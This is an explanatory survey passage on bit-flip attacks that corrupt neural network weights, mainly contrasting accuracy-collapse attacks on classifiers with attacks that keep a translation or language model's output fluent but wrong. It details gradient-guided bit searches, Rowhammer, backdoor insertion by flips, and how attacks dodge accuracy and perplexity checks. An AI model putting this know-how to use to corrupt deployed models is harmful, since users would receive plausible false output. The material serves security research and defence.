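# Attacks that corrupt a text generator's weights but keep its output fluent, compared with attacks that destroy its accuracy

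## Stored weights, flipped bits and fluent text

A bit-flip attack changes a few of the bits that store a trained neural network's weights. The network still runs, but its computations change. Most published attacks do obvious damage. For example, an image classifier may do no better than guessing, or a chatbot may print strings of symbols. A smaller group of attacks targets networks that write text and tries to make the text wrong but still fluent. This is harder to do, and the damage is probably harder to notice, because readers can recognize a well-formed sentence as false only if they know the correct answer.

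Most of these text-writing networks are language models. A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the next word has a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". The program picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It builds the whole answer this way, so a wrong token early on affects everything after it. Translation systems and image captioners work the same way but also take the source sentence or the picture as input.

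The model computes the probabilities through a great many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which it learns in training. All the numbers set by training are called parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters. In many networks, the parameters also include a much smaller number of added constants, called biases. At the last step, the model has one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 1 to a token's score therefore multiplies its odds against every other token by e, about 2.7.

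### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A computer can store a weight such as 0.37 in several ways. The most relevant compact format here, INT8, stores each weight as an 8-bit integer and multiplies it by a shared scale. *How a Bit Becomes a Story* (Haider, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which divides the largest absolute value in a row of weights by 127 to get the scale s, then divides each weight w by s and rounds the result to get the integer q.

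s = max|w| / 127,  q = round(w / s),  w ≈ s · q

With a scale of 0.01, the stored integer 37 represents a weight of 0.37. In binary, 37 is 00100101. In this format, called two's complement, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right, so 37 is 32 + 4 + 1. Flipping the leftmost bit changes the integer to 37 − 128 = −91 and the weight to −0.91. Flipping the rightmost bit changes the weight only to 0.36, which will hardly matter.

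Suppose that the weight changed to −0.91 is in the last layer, where it is multiplied by 2 and added to the score of the token "all" in the example above. Its contribution to the score falls from 0.74 to −1.82. This drop of 2.56 cuts the odds of "all" against each other token by a factor of about 13. The probability of "all" falls from 44% to about 6%, and that of "the" rises from 33% to about 56%. The model will now most likely write "so long and thanks for the", which is still good English. Most weights are in earlier layers, where a change can affect the scores of many tokens at once and the result is much harder to predict.

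No INT8 flip can move a weight further than this one did, because the top bit is worth 128 steps of the scale, here 1.28. The new value has to lie between −1.28 and 1.27. A flip in a floating-point format can change a weight by much more, because these formats work like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, a group of bits for the exponent (a power of two) and the rest for the digits, or mantissa. The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits, and the top one counts for 16, so switching it on multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The FP16 rows of this table come from *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), which works through the example of a weight of 0.5.

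| Format | Weight before | Flipped bit | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.37 | lowest | 0.36 |
| INT8, scale 0.01 | 0.37 | top | −0.91 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.500488 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |

BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, the highest of which has a place value of 128. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) point out in *TFL* that flipping this bit can produce an infinite value and cause errors during computation.

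Few INT8 models are INT8 throughout, so a flipped bit can still cause a large jump. They keep small blocks of numbers, such as biases and the weights of normalization layers, in wider formats. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one random flip moved the final scores of six small and medium-sized classifiers. On average, the squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical 32-bit bias block as for a flip in a typical INT8 block. In the study's four language models, random flips nearly always miss the sensitive places because the 8-bit weights hold over 99.96% of the parameter bits. Up to 64 random flips brought a language model down to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs.

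Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits in a model's weights from software. It repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells, which makes charge leak from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. *BitHydra* (2025) explains that this alters the copy of the weights in memory and leaves the file on disk intact. Most Rowhammer research concerns ordinary main memory, though *Invisible Hands* (2025) cites a 2025 demonstration on graphics memory.

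### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Perplexity is the most common measure of whether a corrupted model's text still reads well. To calculate it, a language model assigns each of the text's N tokens a probability p, given the preceding tokens. The cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over the N tokens, and the perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy.

cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ  perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

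If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to three successive tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.693. Their average, the cross-entropy, is 0.924, and the perplexity is exp(0.924), or about 2.52. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had picked among two and a half equally likely tokens at each step. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000 on any text. Because the exponential function is increasing, cross-entropy and perplexity rise and fall together on the same text.

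Whose probabilities, though, and on which text? The papers on fluent attacks differ here, and the same word covers two quite different measurements.

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) run the damaged model over WikiText, a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles, and record the probability it gives to each next token. This measures how well the model still predicts ordinary English, but it does not test any text the model writes. Haider and colleagues have the damaged captioner write a caption, then score it with an undamaged model, DistilGPT2. This tests the output, but only for how predictable its wording is.

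The perplexity an outside model assigns to generated text and the generator's own perplexity on a fixed text can disagree, and neither measures whether a sentence is true. A captioner so badly damaged that it writes "a man is riding a horse" under every picture would get a low perplexity from an outside model every time, while its own perplexity on a Wikipedia article might be very high. Perplexity on a fixed text can also change little when an attack badly damages a few predictions, because it averages over many tokens. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on a passage of 1,000 tokens and an attack makes ten of them (perhaps the names and dates) a thousand times less probable, the cross-entropy rises by only 0.069 and the perplexity rises to about 21.4.

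Comparing perplexities across papers is risky even when the text has the same name, so only before-and-after comparisons within one setup mean much. Xu and colleagues report a perplexity of 23.9 on WikiText for Qwen3-8B in INT8 before any attack. *TFL* reports WikiText figures of 8.1 to 8.5 for the same model in BF16 *after* an attack. If those are also perplexities, as seems likely, the attacked model scored far better than the healthy one, which must be because the two groups ran the test differently.

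### Collapse, a chosen wrong class, and fluent corruption

Most attacks aim for accuracy collapse, in which task accuracy falls to chance or to zero across ordinary inputs. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Peru replies "%% vor ize ize (on)", and it answers every other question with similar nonsense. Chance is 25% on a quiz with four options and about zero when the model has to write out the answer. A score well below 25% on the quiz is worse than blind guessing and suggests that the output no longer has the form of an answer.

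In targeted misclassification, the attacker makes a classifier assign a chosen class to chosen inputs. A camera system might classify one stop sign as a speed limit sign and get every other sign right. Overall accuracy barely changes, so testing on an ordinary test set would probably not reveal the attack.

Fluent corruption is wrong output that still reads as ordinary language. For example, a chatbot might answer, "The capital of Peru is Arequipa, a city in the south of the country." The sentence is grammatical and Arequipa is a city in southern Peru, but the capital is Lima.

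These categories overlap. An attack that produces fluent wrong answers to nearly every question also takes benchmark accuracy close to zero, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from an attack that produces gibberish. Someone has to read the text or score it in some other way. An attacker may also want one chosen false answer in fluent prose, which is the closest equivalent to making a classifier output a chosen wrong class. Haider and colleagues complain that most earlier methods did nothing to preserve the quality of the generated text. This problem hardly arises for classifiers, because a class label is always well formed.

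### What "stealthy" means

Nearly every attack in this literature claims to be stealthy or sneaky, and the authors do not all mean the same thing.

Some papers call an attack stealthy when it changes few bits. *TFL* aims for fewer than 50 flips, partly for this reason. Others mean that the changed weights look normal. In SBFA, Guo and colleagues only accept a flip if the new value stays between the smallest and largest original weights of its layer. In a layer that runs from −1 to 1, 0.5 can become −0.5 but not 32,768. INT8 already prevents such large jumps, because the format cannot hold a value much beyond the weight that set the scale. Xu and colleagues mean that the output looks normal, which is the sense that matters for fluent corruption.

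An attack can be stealthy in one of these ways and obvious in another, so calling it "stealthy" is nearly useless without saying in which sense. SBFA is very stealthy in its bit flips and stored weights, because it usually needs only one flip and keeps the weight in range. But it reduces accuracy to zero or close to it on most of the models tested, and *TFL*, by the same three authors, describes the typical result as nonsensical or obviously corrupted output. SilentStriker is designed to keep the answers readable, but it uses 50 flips on an INT8 model and always flips the top bit, which is the biggest change available.

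### What the attacker knows and can do

The usual threat model assumes an attacker who knows the architecture and every weight, can compute gradients (how strongly the model's error responds to each weight) and can flip chosen bits. SBFA, SilentStriker, *TFL* and the captioning work of Haider and colleagues all use it. Most authors call this attacker "white-box", but usage varies. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls an attacker with the weights and gradients "gray-box" and reserves "white-box" for one who also knows how the defence works. *Invisible Hands* uses "gray-box" for an attack without gradients, data or weights.

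An attacker can plausibly know the weights when the victim runs a model that anyone can download. Flipping exactly the chosen bits is harder, because only some memory cells can flip and the memory chip determines which. For a chip in which one bit in 100 million can flip, with 1 GiB of memory to choose from, Abumandour and colleagues estimate that placing one exact bit succeeds with probability 0.0026, and placing 28 exact bits with probability of about 2 × 10^−113. Such a chip is unusually resistant to bit flips. In an earlier survey of 40 modules of DDR4, a widespread type of memory, the median was 33 flippable bits per million. With that value, the same formula makes placing a single exact bit almost certain, but the probability of placing 28 is still below 10^−16. The formula is crude (it treats weak cells as independent and splits the memory evenly among the wanted bits), and an attacker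 can do better by searching only among bits that the chip can flip. Still, an attack that requires flipping 50 specific bits would be hard to carry out.

Abumandour and colleagues get around this with CoarseHammer, an attack that needs neither the weights nor exact bits, because it works with a flip anywhere in the small high-precision blocks. It makes the model's accuracy collapse. It does not select for readable text, and probably could not without some way of measuring how each flip changes the output.

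Many papers simulate the flips in software. Haider and colleagues edit the quantized weights to emulate hardware faults, and they treat their results as an upper bound on the damage that real faults could do. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can use Rowhammer and run their experiments on five graphics processors. Simulation is enough to study what happens to the text, because a model with a given bit flipped computes the same thing whatever caused the flip. But a simulated flip count is weak evidence about whether anyone could carry out the attack. In *TFL*, however, Guo and colleagues searched for the bits on a server and then flipped them with Rowhammer on a desktop machine with DDR3, an older type of memory. They also tested Rowhammer on one DDR4 module.

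## 2019 to 2020: attacks on classifiers aim at lost accuracy or a chosen wrong class

Early work on bit-flip attacks was mostly about image classifiers, and the way a classifier works suggested two goals, which were to lower its accuracy or to make it output a chosen wrong class. A classifier gives a probability to each class in a short, fixed list and outputs the most probable one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet has 1,000.

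An attacker needs a loss, which is a number to raise or lower, and can compute one from a labelled picture. This loss is the cross-entropy, here −ln of the probability the model gives the correct class. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.105. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Raising the average loss over a batch of pictures ruins accuracy. Replacing the correct label with a wrong one and lowering the loss pulls the pictures toward that wrong class. Neither attack had to preserve fluency, because a classifier outputs a class instead of text. Researchers could score both attacks with accuracy, which the field already reported.

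### One flip in a floating-point model

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers and measured what share of the original accuracy each flip removed.

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The researchers called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a relative drop in accuracy of more than 0.1. A fall from 80% to 72%, for example, is a relative drop of exactly 0.1. They tried every bit in eight small classifiers of handwritten digits. Testing every bit in VGG16, an ImageNet model with 138 million parameters, would have taken about 942 days. For the five ImageNet models, they therefore flipped only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters, and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images.

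In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Every model had at least one parameter where a single bit flip removed more than 90% of the accuracy. The damage occurs because flipping an exponent bit can greatly change a parameter's value. When Hong and colleagues compared flip directions in five models, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Most of the models also use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and so often cancels the effect of a huge negative weight. In the one model with a function that lets negative values through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable.

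The Rowhammer part of the study is a simulation based on measurements of 12 memory setups. The team first tried a physical machine but decided that the results would be hard to generalize. The simulated attacker flipped bits in the memory of a program running VGG16, with no control over where they landed. On average, 15.6 of 25 runs per setup did significant damage, and only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program.

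In the one small digit classifier tested, storing the weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) cut the share of parameters vulnerable to a single bit flip from 49% to zero. A single flip may therefore do little to an INT8 model, but this result doesn't rule out damage from several well-chosen flips.

### Progressive Bit Search

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) attacked 8-bit models. They found that 100 random flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million weight bits, lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker would have to find the few bits that strongly affect accuracy, and testing all 93 million one by one is impractical. The paper's method, Progressive Bit Search, uses gradients to narrow the choice.

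One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of every weight, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. A flip changes its weight by a known amount, so its effect is roughly

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

Rakin and colleagues write this as a gradient for each bit, which is equivalent because each bit adds a fixed amount to its weight. The most damaging flip may not be in the weight with the largest gradient. In an invented example, an INT8 layer with a scale of 0.01 has two weights. Weight A is 0.37 with a gradient of 0.5, and weight B is 0.20 with a gradient of −0.4.

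| Flip | Change in weight | Gradient | Estimated change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, top bit | −1.28 | 0.5 | −0.64 |
| A, next bit | +0.64 | 0.5 | +0.32 |
| B, top bit | −1.28 | −0.4 | +0.51 |

A has the larger gradient, but flipping its top bit moves the weight in the direction that improves the predictions. The best an attacker can do with A is +0.32, so B is the better target. A weight with a small gradient can still be a good target if its layer has a large scale, because each flip there moves the weight further.

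The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which is a poor assumption for a jump of 128 steps. Progressive Bit Search therefore uses it only to choose candidates, then measures what they really do:

1. Run a batch of pictures through the model and compute the gradients.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest estimated effect, provided that the flip should raise the loss. Measure the loss and restore the bit.
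3. Keep the flip from the layer where the measured loss was highest.
4. Start again with the changed model, until accuracy is low enough.

ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so a dozen rounds need only a few hundred trial runs. The attack recomputes the gradients each round because one flip can change which other bits are worth flipping. Rakin and colleagues used the undamaged model's own outputs as the correct answers, so the attacker doesn't need labelled pictures.

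In the best-known result, a median of 13 bit flips over five trials cut the ImageNet accuracy of an INT8 ResNet-18 from 69.5% to below 0.2%, where guessing scores 0.1%. The result is better known as a drop from 69.8% to 0.1%, but 69.8% is the accuracy of the full-precision model. The larger ResNet-50 needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older design, needed 17.

The loss of accuracy can depend heavily on which layer the flips are in. On a VGG16 model for CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers. They note that this may not hold for every design, since the flips in ResNet models were spread more evenly across layers.

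### DeepHammer

Progressive Bit Search assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) dropped that assumption. Their search ranks several bits in each layer and tries only those that the attacker can flip in memory. They then made the flips with Rowhammer on a desktop machine with DDR3 memory.

Between 2 and 24 flips reduced every model's accuracy to roughly chance or below. The abstract counts 12 architectures, but the results cover 11, one of which, VGG-11, was tested on two datasets. The accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact network meant for phones, fell from 72% to 0.19% on ImageNet after two flips. After preparation, each attack took less than ten minutes.

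Yao and colleagues found about 600,000 flippable bits in the memory, which made it very prone to flipping. When they kept only a random 0.1% of these bits in their calculations, the search no longer reached its goal on two of four models. They also found that flipping extra bits tended to reduce the damage, so imprecise hammering would have weakened the attack.

The damaged models put almost every input into one class rather than guessing at random. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always outputs "frog" scores 10%, the same as random guessing. Two speech models ended at about 3.3%, well below the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 commands, possibly because they almost always output one command that was rare in the test set.

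The class that the attacked model predicted most often depended heavily on the pictures used to compute the gradients. With a batch taken entirely from one CIFAR-10 class, 18 bit flips sent 99.63% of all test pictures to that class. The attacker could therefore choose the wrong class by choosing the batch, though accuracy still collapsed.

### Choosing the wrong class and sparing the rest

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) includes the attacker's choice of class in the loss. In its main ImageNet example, the attacker wants the model to classify every hen as a goose and still classify everything else correctly.

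loss = cross-entropy of hen pictures against "goose" + cross-entropy of other pictures against their correct labels

The first term falls as the model labels more hens as geese, and the second rises if a flip causes errors in the other classes. The search works like Progressive Bit Search but keeps the flip with the lowest loss instead of the highest. Rakin and colleagues also tested versions without the second term. Their results can be compared with those of the earlier attacks because all used an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

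| Attack | Aim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progressive Bit Search | any errors | 69.5% | below 0.2% | 13 |
| DeepHammer | any errors | 69.5% | 0.2% | 24 |
| T-BFA | every picture to one class | 69.2% | 0.2% | 33 |
| T-BFA | hen to goose | 69.2% | 32% | 17 |
| T-BFA | hen to goose, other classes preserved | 69.2% | 59% | 27 |

The T-BFA figures are averages over three runs. The flip count in the last row varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17. Both hen attacks succeeded on all the test images of hens, but there were only 25.

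Adding the second term preserved 27 points of accuracy and took about ten more flips. But anyone who reran the standard test would still see a ten-point loss. ImageNet's validation set has 50 hens among 50,000 pictures, so getting every hen wrong can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 of a point. The rest of the loss is damage to other classes. On CIFAR-10, the smaller ResNet-20 started at 92% accuracy and kept 88% for the best pair of classes, but only 31% for the worst.

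Floating-point models are easier to attack this way. Hong and colleagues ran a small test that looked for single bit flips that would change a model's answer for one chosen picture while reducing its accuracy by less than 5% in relative terms. In one of their digit classifiers, such a flip in any one of 141 parameters could make the model classify a 4 as a 6.

### Backdoors

An attacker can also plant a backdoor, or Trojan, which makes a model misclassify pictures that contain a chosen pattern, called a trigger, but behave normally otherwise. Earlier attacks inserted the backdoor during training. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, proposed adding one to a running model with bit flips. Their loss again has two terms, one pushing pictures with the trigger toward the chosen class and the other keeping ordinary pictures correctly classified. They first design a trigger that strongly activates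 certain inputs to the last layer, then adjust the last-layer weights attached to those inputs.

On CIFAR-10, 84 bit flips sent 92% of the pictures with the trigger to the chosen class, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92% to 82%. With 413 flips, the success rate was 93% and accuracy was 89%. On ImageNet, changing 150 weights gave a success rate of 99.98% and an accuracy of 69.1%, very close to that of a healthy ResNet-18. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger, so an accuracy test would probably miss this backdoor.

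Rakin and colleagues also defined a "stealthiness ratio":

stealthiness ratio = (accuracy + success rate − 100) / number of weights changed

This is a poor measure of how well an attack hides, because dividing by the number of weights mixes up two senses of stealth, few changes and normal behaviour. The 84-flip attack changes 24 weights and scores 3.1, while the 413-flip attack does far less damage to accuracy but scores only 0.85 because it changes 97 weights.

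The trigger can reveal the attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, it covered almost 10% of the picture. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) reports that a simple classifier could tell TBT's trigger pictures from clean ones with 98% success, using heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model. Its own attack alters pictures more subtly and reaches 95% success on ImageNet with 10 bit flips. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) uses no trigger and aims to change the model's answer for one unaltered picture.

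Most early bit-flip backdoors were only simulated. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, claimed the first complete one on real hardware. A later method, OneFlip, needs to flip only one bit in the model. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that only about 0.05% of memory cells may be vulnerable, so an attacker may be unable to flip the chosen bit. It adds that unintended flips nearby can wreck a floating-point model and expose the attack.

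### What carried over to language models

These attacks are hard to see in accuracy statistics because the second term of the loss keeps other answers correct, but that term doesn't constrain how a wrong answer reads. In a text generator, lowering the probability of the correct answer "Lima" could produce "Arequipa" or a row of symbols, and a loss that only penalizes the correct answer doesn't distinguish between them.

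Later attacks on language models, both those that produce gibberish and those that change only chosen answers, kept much of the method. They still rank possible changes with gradients, and many still search in rounds, testing the best candidates on the model before choosing what to flip. But attackers needed a different loss to get fluent wrong answers. Deliang Fan, who worked on Progressive Bit Search, TBT, DeepHammer and T-BFA, and Chaitali Chakrabarti, who worked on T-BFA, later wrote the language-model papers *SBFA* and *TFL* with Guo.

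## 2021: a translation model made to output a chosen fluent sentence

Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *Seeds of SEED*, attacked machine translation with a method they call NMT-Stroke. They saw that because people read translations, they will probably notice if the tampering breaks the grammar, a difficulty that attackers of image classifiers don't have. But a translation model can write any sentence, so an attacker who can steer it has far more outputs to choose from than a classifier's list of classes. A diagram in the paper illustrates the aim with a German sentence meaning "It is the best of times, it was the worst of times", which the model translates as "Try again, fail again, Fail better".

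### What one flip does to a translation

The researchers first tested flips made without trying to keep the text readable. They measured the damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches the wording of a human reference translation.

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four. B lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat today" and the model writes "the cat sat on a mat today", the four shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and the BLEU is 49. One different word in seven roughly halves the score, so even good translations usually score far below 100.

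Cai and colleagues tested OPUS-MT, a freely available academic system, on German-to-English translation. Its BLEU score was 25.69 before any damage. They stored its weights as 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have 11 exponent bits and are unusually wide for a neural network. They flipped bits at random and had the damaged model translate 100 inputs. Even more than 10,000 flips did no noticeable harm if they all missed the weights' top exponent bits. Flipping a single top exponent bit could ruin the translation, depending on which part of the model it was in.

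| Part of the model | BLEU after a top-exponent flip | Reported drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, query weights | 25.49 | 0.78% |
| Attention, key weights | 25.39 | 1.17% |
| Attention, value weights | 0.01 | 99.61% |
| Attention, output weights | 0.01 | 99.61% |
| Feed-forward network, first layer | 0.08 | 99.30% |
| Feed-forward network, second layer | 0.01 | 99.61% |
| Normalization layers | 1.67 | 93.50% |
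| Final layer | 0.14 | 99.50% |

The last two columns don't quite agree. A fall from 25.69 to 0.01 is a drop of 99.96%, while a drop of 99.61% would leave a BLEU of about 0.10. The translations are useless at either score. In the paper's example, the model translates a German sentence about a text as "of" repeated over and over. The drops for query and key weights are smaller than the spread between trials, so they may be noise.

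Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to how attention works. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can draw on, using separate weights for queries, keys and values. It compares the query with each key, and a softmax turns the results into shares. It then averages the values, weighted by those shares, and the output weights transform the average. Query and key weights affect only the shares, so by their account the worst a flip there can do is shift the shares toward the wrong tokens.

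Suppose three tokens have values of 2, 4 and 6 and get attention shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weighted average is 2.8. If a corrupted key moves all the attention to the third token, the average becomes 6, which is wrong but still an ordinary number that later layers can process. If a corrupted value weight turns the first value into 10^300, the average becomes about 7 × 10^299, which overwhelms every later calculation.

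This explanation is plausible, but the researchers say only that they believe it and report no test of it, such as comparing the shares before and after a flip. The experiment also flipped one bit at a time, so it provides little evidence about what many well-chosen flips in query and key weights could do.

### Copying a sentence that already reads well

Progressive Bit Search, the standard method for attacking classifiers, searches for bit flips that raise the loss on correct answers. On a translation model, this would probably produce output like "of of of". NMT-Stroke instead starts with a fluent target sentence and searches for flips that lower the cross-entropy towards it, much as T-BFA does with a chosen wrong class.

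The search uses batches of 32 source sentences, all with the same target. As the loss approaches zero, the model gives each token of the target a probability close to 1, whatever the source sentence is.

The output is fluent only because the target sentence is. Cai and colleagues picked an English sentence at random from a translation dataset, and used its translation for models that output French or German. Because the target already reads well, the loss needs no separate term for grammar or readability. The later attacks SilentStriker and BLADE, which don't fix the wording in advance, both need one.

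The researchers also ruled out the top exponent bit, because flipping it either changed nothing or produced unnatural text. They allowed only the sign bit and the three lowest exponent bits. The effect of a flip depends heavily on the size of the weight, as two hypothetical weights show.

| Flipped bit | 0.75 becomes | 3 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | −0.75 | −3 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 6 |
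| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.1875 | 12 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.047 | 48 |
| Top exponent bit (ruled out) | about 1.3 × 10^308 | almost 0 |

A weight between −2 and 2 stays in that range no matter which allowed bit is flipped. A weight outside that range can change much more, so it may be worth flipping even if its gradient is small. In each layer, the search therefore considers both the weights with the largest gradients and those with the largest absolute values, and for each weight it picks the allowed bit that would change it most. Like Progressive Bit Search, NMT-Stroke then ranks the flips by gradient times change and tries the top one from each layer on the model. Unlike Progressive Bit Search, it keeps the flip that gives the lowest loss.

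The search stops when more than 90% of the outputs match the target exactly and the BLEU is above 85.

### How many flips it took

Unlike the BLEU in the fault study, this BLEU must compare the output with the attacker's sentence, so a high score means that the attack worked. The paper's term for this score, "post-attack translation quality", is easy to misread. The attacked models would score close to zero against correct translations.

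Cai and colleagues tested OPUS-MT and two sizes of Google's T5 on 3,000 sentences. The models have 77 million to 248 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers ran each attack twice, once choosing freely among the allowed bits and once using only those that Rowhammer could flip on their test machine.

| Model and languages | Target tokens | Flips | Exact match | BLEU | Flips (Rowhammer) | Exact match (Rowhammer) | BLEU (Rowhammer) |
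| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-small, English–German | 14 | 43 | 98.81% | 96.11 | 77 | 94.91% | 91.76 |
| T5-small, English–French | 21 | 79 | 96.80% | 87.40 | 93 | 97.30% | 85.49 |
| T5-base, English–German | 14 | 58 | 98.99% | 92.58 | 63 | 98.18% | 86.12 |
| T5-base, English–French | 21 | 39 | 98.21% | 88.24 | 48 | 91.31% | 87.38 |
| OPUS-MT, German–English | 16 | 57 | 98.78% | 89.59 | 80 | 97.00% | 86.04 |
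| OPUS-MT, French–English | 16 | 76 | 91.98% | 95.76 | 66 | 91.82% | 90.18 |

The attack succeeded every time. Flipping 57 chosen bits made OPUS-MT output the attacker's sentence for nearly every input, whereas 10,000 random bit flips outside the top exponent bit had no noticeable effect.

The Rowhammer columns come from a simulation, not from hammering a running translation model. The researchers mapped the flippable cells of a machine with DDR3 memory, then accepted a bit flip only if the bit's position within a memory page matched one of those cells. The paper's text gives a range of 48 to 80 flips for this version, but the table goes up to 93.

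For French–English, the attack needed fewer flips with the Rowhammer limit than without it. The limit only rules out some flips, so the unlimited search must have missed a smaller set that worked. The search picks the best single flip in each round and never revisits earlier choices. Cai and colleagues noticed that the unlimited search had chosen several bits in the normalization layers, and they suspect that too many flips there send the loss in a wrong direction that later flips have to correct.

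The number of flips also depends on the target sentence. For T5-small, a 10-token target took 26 flips and a 40-token target took 332. OPUS-MT needed 33 flips for 10 tokens and 291 for 32, and at 40 tokens the attack had still failed after 400 flips. Even among 100 different targets of the same length, 15 tokens, T5-small needed between 22 and 131 flips and OPUS-MT between 57 and 171. The paper's headline figure for the unlimited search, "fewer than 80", therefore depends partly on a lucky choice of sentence.

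### How well it hides

Someone who sees a single translation and can't read the source has no reason to be suspicious, because the sentence is ordinary English, French or German. It would also pass a perplexity check.

But the model gives nearly every input the same sentence, so two queries will usually expose the fault, even to someone who knows neither language. At T5-small's match rate of 98.81%, two randomly chosen source sentences would both produce the target about 98% of the time. At the lowest rate in the table, 91.31%, they would do so about 83% of the time. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, a 2026 study, raises the possibility that patterns across many inputs conceal or reveal an attack, and this repetition is a clear example of a revealing pattern.

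The few outputs that miss the target may also reveal the attack. In five of the six attacks without the Rowhammer limit, the BLEU is lower than the exact-match rate. That can't happen if BLEU is averaged over sentences, because every exact match scores 100. More likely, the score pools the words of all the outputs, and a few very long failures lower it. For T5-small in French, failures that shared no words with the target would have to be about four times its length to explain the score. The paper doesn't describe these failures, but they could well be repetitive nonsense such as "of of of".

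Two other attacks on translation from 2021 were meant to preserve the system's normal translation quality. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) plants false material in the training data so that the system mistranslates a chosen term, such as "Albert Einstein". Because a substantial drop in overall translation quality could reveal the attack, the paper measures BLEU on a standard test set. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), the attacker's phrase is meant to appear only when the source text contains a trigger. NMT-Stroke would fail an ordinary quality test. T-BFA had already shown how to add a second term to the loss that keeps other answers correct. Cai and colleagues cite that paper, but their own loss has no such term.

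### What later papers can still claim as a first

NMT-Stroke corrupts a translation model's weights but keeps its output fluent. It appeared four years before the papers that claim to be the first of their kind, so some of the wording in those papers is too broad.

Xu and colleagues call SilentStriker "the first stealthy bit-flip attack against LLMs" (large language models), a claim they kept in the version published at NeurIPS 2025. They cite NMT-Stroke only for the point that one corrupted weight can cause errors in token after token, although it had already used flipped bits to produce fluent wrong output. Their claim to be first holds if "LLM" means a general-purpose model with billions of parameters, since the largest model Cai and colleagues attacked had 248 million. SilentStriker also works on compressed weights, including INT8, and the model produces its own wrong answer to each question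 instead of a sentence chosen by the attacker.

Haider and colleagues write that earlier work had shown faults to be a danger to transformers "in non-generative tasks", and that theirs is the first study of how flipped bits change the meaning of captions while preserving the grammar. The first claim is incomplete because NMT-Stroke attacks translation, which is a generative task, and their review of related work doesn't mention it. NMT-Stroke doesn't contradict the second claim, which is about image captioning. BLADE also differs from NMT-Stroke in that it searches for a caption that departs from the correct one, with no replacement text chosen beforehand.

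In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues claim the first targeted bit-flip attack on large language models that produces the attacker's answer to selected prompts without widespread damage to the model's other answers. The ability to select prompts is new, since NMT-Stroke gave the attacker complete control over the wording but none over which inputs were affected. *TFL* doesn't cite NMT-Stroke, although its acknowledgments thank Fan Yao, who co-wrote NMT-Stroke, for help with Rowhammer.

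## 2024 to 2026: a few flipped bits turn language models' text into gibberish

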